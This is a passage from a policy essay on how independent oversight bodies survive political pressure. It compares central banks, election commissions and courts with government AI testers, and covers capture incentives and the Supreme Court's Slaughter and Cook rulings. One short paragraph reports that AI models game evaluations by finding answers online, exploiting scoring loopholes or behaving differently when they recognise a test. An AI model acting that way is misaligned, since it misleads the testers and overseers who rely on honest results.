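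### The same temptation in AI testing

Jamison applies the commitment argument to regulators generally, arguing that companies invest less if they fear the government will change the rules after they have spent the money. An AI tester's problem is closer to the original commitment problem. A government promises honest tests, and businesses and the public come to rely on them. If a national company's system then does badly in a test just before an important launch, softening the result would spare the company and perhaps some jobs, and it would work because people trust the tester.

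Suppose that one advanced model in five is dangerous and that testers always detect the danger. If they publish honestly, a clean report means that a model is safe. If ministers soften half of the bad results, then of every 100 models, 80 safe ones and 10 dangerous ones get clean reports, so one clean report in nine is false. If ministers soften all of the bad results, every model gets a clean report and buyers learn nothing from it, even though most of the reports are true. As with inflation, once people expect the cheating, the government no longer benefits from it, but the damage remains.

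Legal protection should work better for AI testers than for central banks in one respect, because it doesn't have to hold for as long. A central bank has to hold out until wages adjust, which may take a year or more, while the critical period for a tester may last only days. It lasted six days with Mythos, and no government could get a change in the law through Parliament that quickly without everyone noticing. Reputation is also a weaker substitute for law in AI testing than in monetary policy. Shoppers notice inflation whether or not the government admits it, but a softened test result may stay hidden until the model does some harm, and perhaps even after that.

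The idea of appointing a deliberately strict official applies less well to AI. Governments are nearly always tempted to allow too much inflation, so a central banker who leans the other way corrects the error. With AI, governments can be tempted in either direction. A government might play down the risks of a favoured company's model and exaggerate the risks of models from a foreign rival or a domestic company it has quarrelled with. A tester inclined to rate risks as high would correct the first error but make the second worse.

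A central bank also controls its own policy instrument, whereas an AI tester needs access to a company's model. Fixed terms and protection from removal would not help the tester if the company refused. The tester would need a legal power to compel access, like the one in the EU's AI Act.

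## The case that a body lasts when rival parties need it

A power to compel access is useful only while somebody enforces it and no majority repeals it. Sceptics of legal protection therefore argue that an independent body's survival depends less on the law than on whether enough powerful people gain from it. Once those people stop gaining, the sceptics expect them to repeal the body's protections or find a way round them.

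Even election commissions with strong legal protection depend heavily on others. Governments fund them, civil servants staff many polling stations, and police or soldiers guard them, according to *Understanding election commissions as interdependent institutions*, an essay from the Westminster Foundation for Democracy. In Kenya and South Africa, commissions have struggled through several electoral cycles with budgets that were too small or that the government cut.

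### Insurance against losing power

Politicians who write constitutions often let judges strike down laws, including laws that the same politicians may later want to pass. Ginsburg (2002), in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, explains this as a kind of insurance. A party that may lose the next election wants somewhere to challenge the winners, so it accepts a strong court if

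chance of losing × cost of losing > cost of having judges it can't control

Suppose losing an election would do a party 10 units of harm. If it has a 60% chance of losing, it should accept a court that does it up to 6 units of harm, but if its chance of losing is 10%, it should accept only 1. Dominant parties should therefore want weak courts. The commitment argument predicts the opposite, because small parties most need the reassurance of a strong court when one rival is very large. Ginsburg compared court design in 18 countries with the size of the largest party in the legislature, and found that courts tended to be stronger and more independent where politics was more divided. The sample is small and the test is simple, but the result favours the first prediction over the second.

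Argentina's Peronists seem to have made the same calculation in the 1990s. They had agreed to constitutional changes that would strengthen the courts, but they put them into effect only once they thought they were likely to lose power, according to *Judicial Reform in Argentina in the 1990s*.

The insurance argument explains why a party about to lose power would strengthen a body, but not why the winners would then leave it alone. Ginsburg's answer is that constitutions are hard to amend, which again relies on legal protection. De Figueiredo (2001), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, gives an answer that does not.

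In his model, chance decides which of two groups governs each term. The group in power runs its own programme and can scrap its rival's. A programme that runs alone is worth 1 to its owner and nothing to the other side. If both programmes run, each group gets some amount between 0 and 1. The groups leave each other's programmes alone until one of them breaks the truce, and from then on the other retaliates whenever it governs. For the truce to last, each group must get at least

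1 − d + d × (its chance of governing)

where d is the weight it gives the next term relative to this one. If d is 0.9 and the odds are even, 0.55 each is enough. A group that governs 80% of the time would need 0.82, because it has little reason to fear retaliation.

Close elections therefore make restraint easier. Moe had argued that parties insulate their agencies because of political uncertainty. When de Figueiredo adds insulation to the model as an option with a moderate drawback, only the group that rarely wins uses it. He thinks the model without insulation suits parliamentary systems, where a new majority can easily repeal the last one's protections. Labour's decision to give up its power over the Electoral Commission may be an example of such restraint.

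The truce is demanding, however, because the two sides must create extra value by cooperating. Shares of 0.55 each add up to 1.1, which is more than the 1 that a winner could take alone. Cooperation might create that value if both sides dislike policy that keeps reversing. If one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, the truce fails whatever each side's chance of winning.

### A worked illustration

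Control of a watchdog can be close to that kind of contest. The numbers here are invented to show the logic. Suppose that capturing a body is worth 2 to the governing party now, perhaps because it can bury an awkward report. Next term the captured body will be worth 10 to whoever governs and will cost the other side 10. The party gives next term nine-tenths of the weight of this one, and q is its chance of staying in power. Capture pays if

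2 + 0.9 × [10q − 10(1 − q)] = 2 + 9(2q − 1) > 0

This is true once q exceeds about 39%, so even a party that expects to lose may find capture worthwhile. At even odds, the future gains and losses cancel out and the party keeps the 2 it gained at the start, so it will hold back only if the penalty for capture is more than 2. For a party with an 80% chance of staying in power, the penalty would have to be above 7.4.

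The result changes if a captured body harms the opposition more than it helps the party in power. If the harm is 15 instead of 10, capture no longer benefits the party at even odds, though it does above about 51%. The result also depends on the assumption that restraint now would spare the party later. If the party expects its rival to capture the body anyway, it gains nothing by holding back, and capture benefits it at any odds.

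Expected turnover alone, then, doesn't protect a body. Interference also has to cost the politicians something.

### Someone to blame

A party that takes over an independent body loses a scapegoat. Sarah Binder, a political scientist, and Mark Spindel, an investor, argue in Bloomberg View's *How Congress Governs the Federal Reserve* (2017) that Congress relies on the Fed to steer the economy and to "absorb the blame when it falters". They call the Fed's independence a myth because Congress can always rewrite the law that governs it.

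Between 1947 and 2014, 333 members of Congress introduced 879 bills on the Fed's powers, structure or governance. Very few such bills become law, and Binder and Spindel count only 18 major episodes of reform in the Fed's first century. These were more likely when inflation or unemployment was high, and when one party held both Congress and the White House, since voters then knew which party to hold responsible. Not all of the reforms weakened the Fed. After the financial crisis that began in 2007, Congress limited the Fed's emergency lending but gave it a larger role in regulating finance, so legislators could blame it for more in the next crisis.

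If this is right, frequent attacks can be a sign that a body is useful to its attackers. A legislator who introduces a bill against the Fed that has no chance of passing can side with angry voters without having to set interest rates. The attacks still do harm, because the Fed needs people to believe what it says. In 2015 Congress funded roads partly by taking money from the Fed's capital surplus, to avoid raising the tax on petrol. Binder and Spindel doubt that the Fed would have been such an easy target if the public had thought better of it.

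For now, AI safety institutes make poor scapegoats. A minister can't plausibly blame the British or American institute for allowing the release of a dangerous model, because neither has the power to block one. The minister could say that the institute's testers had found nothing wrong, but that only works if voters know who the testers are.

### Investors who make interference expensive

The people who lend to governments also help protect central banks. On 16 July 2025, reports suggested that President Trump might fire Jerome Powell, the Fed's chair. The interest rate on 30-year government debt rose by more than a tenth of a percentage point in under an hour, to a peak of 5.07%, as Edwards (2025) recounts in *For one hour, investors got a taste of a new world*. Two-year rates fell. Investors evidently expected cheaper credit soon and more inflation later, and central bank independence is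 meant to remove politicians' temptation to make that trade. Trump then said he wasn't going to fire Powell, and the markets recovered.

It is hard to prove that the bond market changed the president's mind, but his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has encouraged the idea. In September 2026 Bessent said the president understood that "the bond market has taken out more governments than howitzers" (Pringle, 2026, *The bond market has taken down more governments than howitzers*). Bessent has to sell the government's debt, though, so he would want investors to believe this.

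Investors don't always react, though. Six weeks after the Powell scare, Trump was trying to remove Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, and long-term rates hardly moved. The only explanation one investor could think of, quoted in Axios' *Why the bond market remains so calm amid Trump's Fed war* (2025), was that bondholders expected Trump to back down. But if investors stay calm because they expect the president to retreat, there is no market reaction to make him do so.

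Investors may also miss subtler kinds of capture. Paul Donovan of the bank UBS told clients in July 2025 that investors and the Fed itself would probably ignore an obvious stooge. He was more worried about someone like Arthur Burns, Richard Nixon's choice for Fed chair, who he said was superficially independent but acted as the president's spokesperson. And some politicians accept the risk of a bad market reaction. Bodea and Garriga (2024) note in *Central banks face threats to their independence* that politicians know about this risk but can still find short-term control of interest rates irresistible, and that political pressure on central banks is common.

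### Who attacks, and when

If an oversight body survives because rival parties need it, attacks on it should come mainly from parties that expect to stay in power and from losing parties that think their opponents have already captured it.

There are many examples of both confident and aggrieved politicians attacking watchdogs. In Hungary, a government with a two-thirds majority changed the membership and jurisdiction of a constitutional court that kept ruling against it. Poland's government, which won an outright majority in 2015, changed judicial appointments and refused to publish some of its constitutional court's decisions (Versteeg 2026, *Judicial Independence and Court Curbing*). Among the aggrieved, Arron Banks wants to scrap the Electoral Commission that fined his campaign, and Howard Lutnick treated the AI institute he inherited from Biden as a censor. But these examples are somewhat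 weak evidence, because most politicians who attack a watchdog feel either confident or wronged.

Britain is harder for the theory to explain. The Conservatives were about 20 points behind in the polls in February 2024, when their first Statement for the Electoral Commission took effect. With a 10% chance of staying in power, the illustration above puts the value of capture at −5.2, so they should have dropped the idea. Perhaps they thought a Statement was too weak to hurt them in opposition, or perhaps they did not weigh the risk. Franklin Roosevelt's plan to add judges to the US Supreme Court also fits the theory only in part. He proposed it in 1937 after a landslide, as the theory predicts, but it failed in a Senate that his own party dominated and had little immediate fear of losing.

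Close competition can also increase the pressure on an independent body. According to *Judges and Politicians*, in countries that are neither secure democracies nor secure dictatorships, weak rulers put more pressure on judges than strong rulers do because they have a greater need for obedient courts. The illustration omits this effect because it holds q fixed. A party with a 35% chance of staying in power would lose 0.7 by capturing a body. But if the body runs elections, and capturing it would raise that chance to 50%, the party would gain 2. This makes an election commission more tempting to capture than an AI tester, whose reports are unlikely to decide many elections.

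A captured body may also stay loyal to the party that captured it. Poland's governing party lost power in 2023, but the judges it had chosen for the constitutional court stayed on. Long terms, which are meant to protect independence, can also protect partisan appointees and make capture worthwhile even for a party that expects to lose.

Finally, a body can last because one powerful group needs it, even if rival parties do not. Thailand's election commission has strong formal independence and can propose that courts dissolve whole parties, but WFD argues that its founders designed it to protect an unelected conservative elite. To give rival parties a stake, some countries let them help choose board members, as Mexico did by letting parties sponsor members of its election commission.

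### Who would defend an AI tester?

An AI testing body would need defenders other than bond investors, because no bond loses value when a government suppresses the results of a safety test. The most likely defenders are AI developers, large customers, allied governments and insurers. Developers and large customers have at least written letters of support.

In October 2024, a technology trade association and an advocacy group led more than 60 signatories in asking Congress to write the US AI Safety Institute into law by the end of the year (ITI and ARI, 2024). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft signed, as did the arms maker Lockheed Martin and the National Retail Federation, whose members buy more AI than they build. Committees in both chambers had already approved bipartisan bills, but Congress passed neither.

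Signing was easy while the government supported the institute. By March 2025 the new administration had fired 73 probationary staff at NIST, the institute's parent agency, according to Axios. Eight trade associations and advocacy groups then defended NIST in a letter to Lutnick, published as i2Coalition's *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025). They credited Trump with starting NIST's AI work and accepted a "security-focused approach", but never mentioned the AI Safety Institute. No leading developer signed in its own name, although the trade associations represent many technology companies. ARI defended the institute by name in a separate letter. The administration kept the institute and gave it a mandate much like the one the eight groups had suggested, so their tact may have helped.

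Developers now have less reason to defend a public tester. Only participating companies can see the rules of the White House's unpublished testing framework, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. A bad result harms a company less if it stays private. Technology executives were still calling for regulation in September 2026, PBS News reported in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), but they have few ways to punish a government that ignores them. Their main leverage over a tester's work is access to their models, and withholding that access would hurt the tester first.

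Allied governments have helped a little. In July 2026, weeks after officials told the US AI centre to pause its public reports, the centre published a joint assessment with the British institute. It found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, didn't stop the model from attempting cyberattacks. A report with a foreign co-author is harder to suppress, but Washington had little reason to suppress criticism of a Chinese model. British ministers lobbied over testing that autumn to defend their own institute's access to American models.

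The centre's most direct defenders have been members of Congress from both parties. In June Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre keep working and, "to the extent possible", publish its research. In August Khanna (2026), a Democrat in the House, asked Lutnick to justify the removal of two directors and the block on reports. He also asked why the centre had deleted documents about its testing agreements with companies, a deletion that Transformer dates to May. Both men stressed the centre's work on Chinese models. Budd praised its findings of security flaws in DeepSeek, and Khanna complained that it no longer published what it learned about Chinese propaganda and censorship.

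This is the kind of shared need that is supposed to make a body last, but it is narrow. It gives both parties a reason to protect tests of Chinese models, but much less reason to protect a test that embarrasses an American company. The letters also did the administration very little harm, and it kept the pause on reports in place.

Bondholders are more effective because each sells to protect their own money. They don't have to organise, and no president can easily punish thousands of anonymous sellers. A company that signs a letter bears the risk of retaliation alone, while its competitors share any benefit. The administration's quarrel with Anthropic makes that risk easy to imagine.

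Insurers could come closest to filling the bondholders' role. An insurer that covers businesses against damage from AI loses money if a tester hides a danger, and it can raise its premiums without anyone's permission. Large customers could refuse to buy a model that has no published government test. There is no public sign that either group has responded this way to interference with the US AI centre. No insurer signed the 2024 letter, though that is weak evidence of the industry's position. Both groups would also need to see test results regularly to notice when some were missing.

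## The case for a narrow task, open methods and a reputation for competence

Other people think an independent body's best protection is its own work, which can win it defenders. If the body does something useful that nobody else can do, and is open about its methods, politicians will find it awkward to overrule.

### How a forester beat the Speaker

Carpenter (2001), in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, studies three American government departments between 1860 and 1930. He calls an agency autonomous when it acts on its own wishes and politicians defer to it even though they would prefer something else. In his account, autonomy requires a reputation, grounded in real ability, for providing a service that politicians can't easily get elsewhere. It also requires supporters so varied that no one party, class or industry accounts for them.

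His first example is Gifford Pinchot, who became head of forestry at the Department of Agriculture in 1898. The federal forest reserves belonged to the Interior Department, and Pinchot wanted them. According to the U.S. Forest Service's *Centennial Mini-Histories of the Forest Service*, he argued that Interior's land office employed political appointees with no training in forestry and that it kept loggers, miners and ranchers waiting for permits.

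Pinchot then gave each group its own reason to support him. The Interior Department had banned grazing on the reserves from 1898 to 1901, so he promised ranchers controlled grazing and opposed wildlife groups' plan for game preserves there. He assured large forest owners in the Pacific Northwest that careful management would put less public timber on the market and raise the value of their own. President Theodore Roosevelt backed the transfer in 1901. Pinchot also publicised his bureau's work until much of the press accepted that nobody knew more about forests than the bureau did.

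Joseph Cannon, a leading Republican in the House, called the bureau a "cheat and a fraud" in a speech and at first had the votes to stop the transfer of the reserves. Two years later, in 1905, Cannon was Speaker and perhaps the most powerful politician in the country, but some members who had applauded his speech had changed sides. Pinchot had the support of the Sierra Club, women's clubs, ranchers' organisations and the National Board of Trade, and Congress gave him the reserves.

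Within months Pinchot was charging the ranchers grazing fees. Congress retaliated in 1907 by barring the president from creating new reserves in six western states without its consent, but Pinchot kept the forests he had. His reputation may only partly explain this, because he was also Roosevelt's friend and regular exercise companion.

Carpenter's comparisons make the argument more convincing. The Interior Department had more formal authority than the Agriculture Department and paid pensions to Civil War veterans in every state, but it mostly did what congressional Republicans and the veterans' lobby wanted. The Interstate Commerce Commission was legally independent but also took orders from Congress. In 1913 Congress asked it to value the railways' assets and expected the job to take ten years, but even crude estimates took twenty.

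The Post Office provides the closest parallel to a partisan attack. It policed obscene material in the mail, with the support of temperance campaigners, social elites and doctors opposed to abortion. When Roosevelt and congressional Republicans tried to use this power against their political opponents, postal officials refused. The example is uncomfortable because Carpenter also describes these officials as the most feared moral police the country had known, which suggests that a good reputation can protect an agency whether or not it uses its power well.

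### Which tasks to hand over

Pinchot was a lobbyist as well as a forester, and an AI tester who copied him would soon look partisan. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, recommends much more modest behaviour. His 2018 book *Unelected Power* lists conditions for giving a task to an independent body, and Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints them. Legislators should be able to state the goal and monitor whether the body meets it. Public preferences should be reasonably stable. The body should not have to make big choices about who gains and loses, society's values or the distribution of political power. It should publish its operating principles and enough data for outsiders to check its work.

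Tucker does not think expertise alone justifies insulating a body from politics. In *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, a Regulatory Review essay based on the book, he points out that experts can publish advice and leave the decisions to politicians. He would insulate a body only where the government needs to make a credible promise. The promise of honest AI test results seems to qualify, even when the tester only gives advice.

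Tucker's main concern is democratic legitimacy, but his conditions also help predict where partisans will attack. A body that makes contested choices gives the losers a reasonable complaint. He thinks Congress delegated too much to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose goals were vague and whose single director had great power. After the 2016 election, the new president's budget director became its acting head.

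The table applies Tucker's conditions to three tasks that a government might give an AI tester.

| Condition | Measuring whether a model can help an attacker | Deciding whether it is safe enough to release | Judging political bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal that legislators can state and monitor | Mostly met | Met only if legislators set a limit on risk | Not met, as there is no agreed neutral point |
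| Settled public preferences | Met | Not met | Not met |
| No big choices about gains, losses or values | Mostly met | Not met | Not met |
| Reasons and data in public | Partly met, as some details would help attackers | Partly met, for the same reason | Easy to meet |

Measuring how much a model helps attackers is the task least open to partisan dispute, because hardly anyone in either party wants attacks to be easier. A tester can count how many of a fixed set of hacking problems a model solves, or compare people who have the model with people who have only a web search. Companies will dispute the results, which may cost them sales, but the tester has not told anyone what to do about those results. The main weakness is secrecy, which makes the tester's work harder for outsiders to judge. Money and Banking describes a similar problem at the Federal Reserve, where outsiders can judge interest-rate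 decisions more easily than bank supervision, which depends on confidential information.

Deciding whether to release a model takes more than measurement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises an amateur's chance of breaking into a hospital network from 1% to 3%. If amateurs make 500 attempts a year, that means ten more break-ins. The same model might help hospitals find their own security flaws, and blocking it would hurt its developer and customers. A tester can estimate the 3%, but it has no expert basis for deciding whether ten more break-ins are too many. Legislators could set a limit, much as Tucker suggests they specify how often they would tolerate a financial crisis. Without a limit, the tester would have to make that choice itself, and whichever side lost would blame it.

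The US AI Safety Institute tried to avoid the role of certifier. Reich (2025), in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, recalls from his time as an adviser there that developers had an interest in its tests because they could say they were not grading themselves. He worried that people would mistake a test for a stamp of approval, and says staff always insisted that "we are not a safety certification agency".

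Measuring political bias is the task most likely to provoke a partisan attack, although it is the easiest to study in the open. A tester could publish all its questions and answers and still face a fair complaint about which questions it chose. The US AI centre has so far measured only foreign political bias. As Khanna notes, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed the centre to study whether Chinese models repeat Chinese Communist Party talking points, and NIST published a "CCP alignment score" comparing the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking with others, including OpenAI's GPT-5. Both American parties regard a high score as a fault, but they would not agree on a correct score for answers about abortion or immigration.

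### How a careful tester works

Even a well-chosen task can attract suspicion if the tester seems free to arrange the result. Someone who runs ten tests and reports only the three that a rival's model failed can mislead readers without writing anything false. The usual remedy is preregistration, which means committing to the methods before seeing the results. AI institutes from ten governments recommend it in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Testers should approve their experiments, and even a draft report, before they start work on the model.

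The guide also tells testers to divide their questions into three sets. They can use a handful to explore how the model behaves and typically 70–80% to find the prompts and settings that bring out its abilities. They should keep the rest unseen for the final score, because adjusting prompts on the scored questions tends to inflate the result. Testers should also keep full logs, record the exact model version and settings, and report a margin of uncertainty. If they find a fault, they should document it and consider rerunning the affected tests.

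The US AI centre followed much of this advice in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. CAISI (2026), as the centre was then called, chose its tests in advance and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check that it had set the model up correctly. The model was roughly level with American models released about two months earlier on the tests DeepSeek chose, but about eight months behind on the centre's tests.

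The report gave V4 a capability score of 800, plus or minus 28, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260, plus or minus 28. Each 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 749, plus or minus 46, which is too close to V4 to rank the two with confidence. The centre also disclosed that it had left one test out of its cost comparison because of technical problems. It reported that V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, a result American companies would not have welcomed.

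Outsiders could not repeat all of this work because the centre kept some questions private. It had good reason to, since a model that has seen the questions in training may get a misleadingly high score. A tester could still allow others to check its work by releasing questions once it has replaced them, or by letting an outside team rerun the tests under a confidentiality agreement.

Tucker also wants a community of experts outside the body who can judge its methods. In January 2026 the centre asked for comments on a draft guide, CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). Researchers replied in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) with their own findings on the reliability of AI agents. The centre did not plan to publish the comments, and so missed a chance to show how it handles criticism. The community is small.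 *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that only a few hundred people, including those in government institutes, work full time on specialised safety evaluation of the most advanced models.

The last recommended habit is to stay silent on matters outside the mandate. Tucker calls this self-restraint, and he would give a body several missions only if they are closely connected and each requires a credible promise. The US centre's mandate makes this difficult. Besides testing, the centre must help "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards, according to NIST, and CAISI's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* (2026) promised to "advocate for U.S. interests". Its minister, Howard Lutnick, has not shown much restraint either. When the centre published an earlier report on DeepSeek in 2025, he credited "President Trump's AI Action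 Plan" and called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", as MeriTalk reported.

Selective publication can undo much of the benefit of good methods. NIST's publication list shows that the centre has continued to issue technical guidance since officials paused its reports in June 2026. It has also posted assessments of three models since then, all Chinese. Readers can check how the centre tested these models but cannot learn whether an American model did worse.

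### Earning a reputation in an unsettled science

The main difficulty with this approach is that nobody yet knows how to test advanced AI very well. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) says there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Models soon reach the top scores on existing tests, and a company may change a model after testing. NIST adds that people often make claims that go beyond what a test measured. For example, a model that answers maths questions accurately may not be good at mathematical reasoning in general.

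Models can also distort the tests. Some find the answers online or exploit a loophole in the scoring. Others behave differently when they recognise a test, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) cites detection rates of up to 80%. American safety officials test cars by driving them into walls with dummies inside, as ABC News describes, and those cars do not behave differently because they are being tested.

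A tester also has few chances to prove itself right. A central bank gets new inflation figures every month, but an AI tester may be warning of a catastrophic attack that is unlikely in any given year. Suppose the tester puts the risk at 5% a year and a critic puts it at 1%. The chance of ten years without an attack is about 60% if the tester is right and 90% if the critic is, so a quiet decade would only slightly favour the critic. The record is even harder to judge if a warning leads a company to fix its model, because the tester will seem to have raised a false alarm.

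Testers can build a record faster by making smaller claims that others can check. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026), who set up the US AI centre and now runs an AI company, calls for interpretable public safety benchmarks and formal checks of a system's reasoning. Formal checks suit claims about mathematics or software better than predictions of what a criminal could do with a model. For the harder questions, Nguyen and colleagues advise testers to say plainly that their early results deserve only provisional confidence. This is honest, but a hostile minister could quote it against the testers.

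A narrow task also has drawbacks. In March 2025 Reich thought the American institute's focus on national security would help it under Trump, because both administrations had reason to worry about biological weapons and cyberattacks. That focus may be part of why it survived. But governments already have other security experts, so the centre finds it hard to be unique in Carpenter's sense. Budd describes how an executive order of June 2026 assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

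The public may also care more about other dangers. Nguyen and colleagues warn that people will not trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. These subjects are harder to fit to Tucker's conditions, because they involve choices about who gains and loses. A tester could still measure some of the effects and leave policy to legislators. It should preferably have a separate committee for each mission, as Tucker recommends. Privacy looks manageable, since a tester can count how often a model reveals personal data. Inequality is much harder, because people disagree about what to measure.

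## The case for control by elected leaders

Tucker would keep contested choices away from independent bodies. Others would let the bodies keep making these choices but end the bodies' independence. They argue that anyone who uses public power over citizens should answer to someone voters can dismiss, and that a body no elected leader can control is a defect in a democracy even when it does good work.

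People often conflate three arguments for control by elected leaders, though it is possible to accept any one and reject the others. The democratic argument is that voters must be able to change policy by changing leaders. The constitutional argument is specific to the United States, whose Constitution gives "the executive Power" to an elected president. The practical argument is that bodies outside elected leaders' control provoke the attacks that destroy them.

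### Changing policy by changing leaders

The Federal Reserve illustrates these critics' worry that voters can wait years for an independent body to change course. Its board has seven governors with staggered 14-year terms, so one term ends every two years. If nobody leaves early, a president fills two seats in four years and has to win re-election to appoint a majority. Voters who want lower interest rates may therefore wait six years or more. The delay is deliberate, though it can be shorter because governors do leave early and Congress can rewrite the Fed's mandate.

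On the right, Caruso (2026), in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, written for the libertarian Pacific Legal Foundation, objects to officials who could make policy and bring cases "with no meaningful check on their power". Conservatives add that letting presidents dismiss such officials isn't partisan. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, an article for the Daily Signal, Smith (2026) stresses that this power belongs to "any president", which would include the next Democrat.

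Neil Gorsuch, a conservative Supreme Court justice, uses history to support this argument in his concurring opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Woodrow Wilson, who signed the law creating the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914, had earlier admired the Prussian bureaucracy and called the public "selfish, ignorant, timid, stubborn, or foolish". Neutral experts were supposed to run the new agencies, but one of the FTC's early members was William Humphrey, a former Republican congressman with close ties to a lumber industry that the FTC had investigated. Gorsuch suspects that politics was bound to influence the agencies, partly because even experts have to weigh competing values when they make policy.

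Populists and the left have long accused central banks of serving bankers and the rich. In 1832 President Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the Second Bank of the United States, refusing "to make the rich richer and the potent more powerful". Wright Patman, a Texas Democrat who chaired the House banking committee from 1963 to 1975, spent decades accusing the Fed of keeping interest rates high to suit bankers. The economist Joseph Stiglitz argued in a 2013 lecture in India that no public institution is truly independent, and that what matters is whom it answers to. The Fed's design partly supports this criticism. Commercial banks own its regional banks, whose representatives help set interest rates, and borrowers have no equivalent seats.

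Clarence Thomas, another conservative justice, describes in his dissent in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) how Senator Nelson Aldrich met representatives of three large New York banks in 1910 to draw up the plan that led to the Fed, and pledged everyone to secrecy.

Defenders of independence reply that voters elect Congress too. Congress chose to create these boards, and more than a dozen presidents accepted them. A presidential vote is also an imprecise means of control, because it has to cover wars, taxes and interest rates at once, and a second-term president can't run again. Voters may even want to bind their leaders in advance, as the theory of insulation holds.

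The democratic argument is strongest when a body makes a decision, such as whether a company may release an AI model. It is much weaker when the body only reports facts, since voters can't punish a president for a danger that officials have hidden from them. It is therefore consistent to want elected leaders to make the decision and an independent tester to publish the evidence.

### The constitutional argument wins in court

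Franklin Roosevelt wanted a more sympathetic FTC for the New Deal, so in 1933 he dismissed Humphrey without giving a cause, though the statute allowed removal only for specific causes. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for back pay. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the justices ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. They reasoned that the FTC assisted Congress and the courts and exercised no part of the executive power. Congress later created dozens of boards with similar protection.

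In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Trump had first nominated Slaughter in 2018. A district judge ruled for her, but on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

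Chief Justice John Roberts argued for the majority that the Constitution puts one person in charge so that the public knows whom to blame. He reasoned that a president needs assistants to do the work, and can't be responsible for those he can't dismiss. Roberts relied on the First Congress, where James Madison argued in 1789 that removal was part of the executive power, and on *Myers v. United States* (1926), in which the Court let a president dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. The FTC makes binding rules, judges cases itself and sues companies, and Roberts counted all three as executive powers.

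He also denied that independence removes politics, writing that an agency free of the president often becomes more subservient to Congress. He quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, then a law professor and now one of the liberal justices who dissented. Kagan had defended presidential direction of agencies as good government, but she had not argued that the Constitution forbids Congress to protect some agencies from that direction. Her article therefore supports the democratic argument better than the constitutional one.

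Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, answered that the Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment. Parliament limited even English kings' power to dismiss officials. Alexander Hamilton, while urging the states to ratify, wrote that the Senate's consent would be necessary "to displace as well as to appoint" officers. Roberts replied that scholars still dispute whether "displace" meant "remove" or "replace". Sotomayor also read the debate of 1789 differently, arguing that the House settled whether the president had any removal power but did not address whether Congress could limit it.

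The old precedent was hard to defend as written, because almost nobody still believed that the FTC exercised no executive power. Even Slaughter's lawyers didn't claim it had none. But Sotomayor argued persuasively that if Congress had given the FTC too much power over the years, the Court could have struck down the excess powers and kept the commissioners' protection from removal. She also doubted that this protection made the FTC unaccountable, because presidents choose its chair and can influence its budget, and its priorities had changed with each administration.

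### Which boards lose protection

The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but its reasoning applies much more widely. Sotomayor expects dozens of boards to come under presidential control, including those that regulate energy, nuclear power and consumer products. She also lists the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial disasters, and the Merit Systems Protection Board, which protects the civil service. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that she named the regulators of broadcasting and the stock market as well.

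Some boards, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, had no written protection against dismissal even before the ruling. Gorsuch notes that the Federal Election Commission had none either, though this made little practical difference until then. The legal case against Trump's dismissal of Ellen Weintraub from the FEC therefore looks much weaker than it did in 2025.

Party balance also suffers. A rule that no party may hold more than three of five seats doesn't stop a president from dismissing the other party's members and leaving their seats empty. The FTC had two commissioners left when the Supreme Court ruled.

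The majority did not decide what happens to specialised courts such as the Tax Court, and it said nothing about the job protections of lower officials and ordinary civil servants. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the opinion's broad language could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees.

### Why Lisa Cook kept her seat

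In August 2025 William Pulte, who ran the federal housing finance agency, accused the Fed governor Lisa Cook of mortgage fraud in a letter. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Fed, she had claimed homes in Michigan and Georgia as her main residence at the same time to get better loan terms. Less than half an hour after Pulte posted the letter online, Trump posted that Cook "must resign, now!!!" Five days later Trump announced that he had dismissed her for cause. No president before him had tried to dismiss a governor in the Fed's 111-year history.

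The Supreme Court ruled on Cook's case on the same day as Slaughter's, voting five to four to let her stay in office while her lawsuit continued. Roberts wrote this opinion too, joined by Brett Kavanaugh and the three liberals. The law allows a president to remove a governor only "for cause", and the majority held that Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline before any decision. A social media post did not provide these. The procedure can be simple, and a written exchange would probably be enough.

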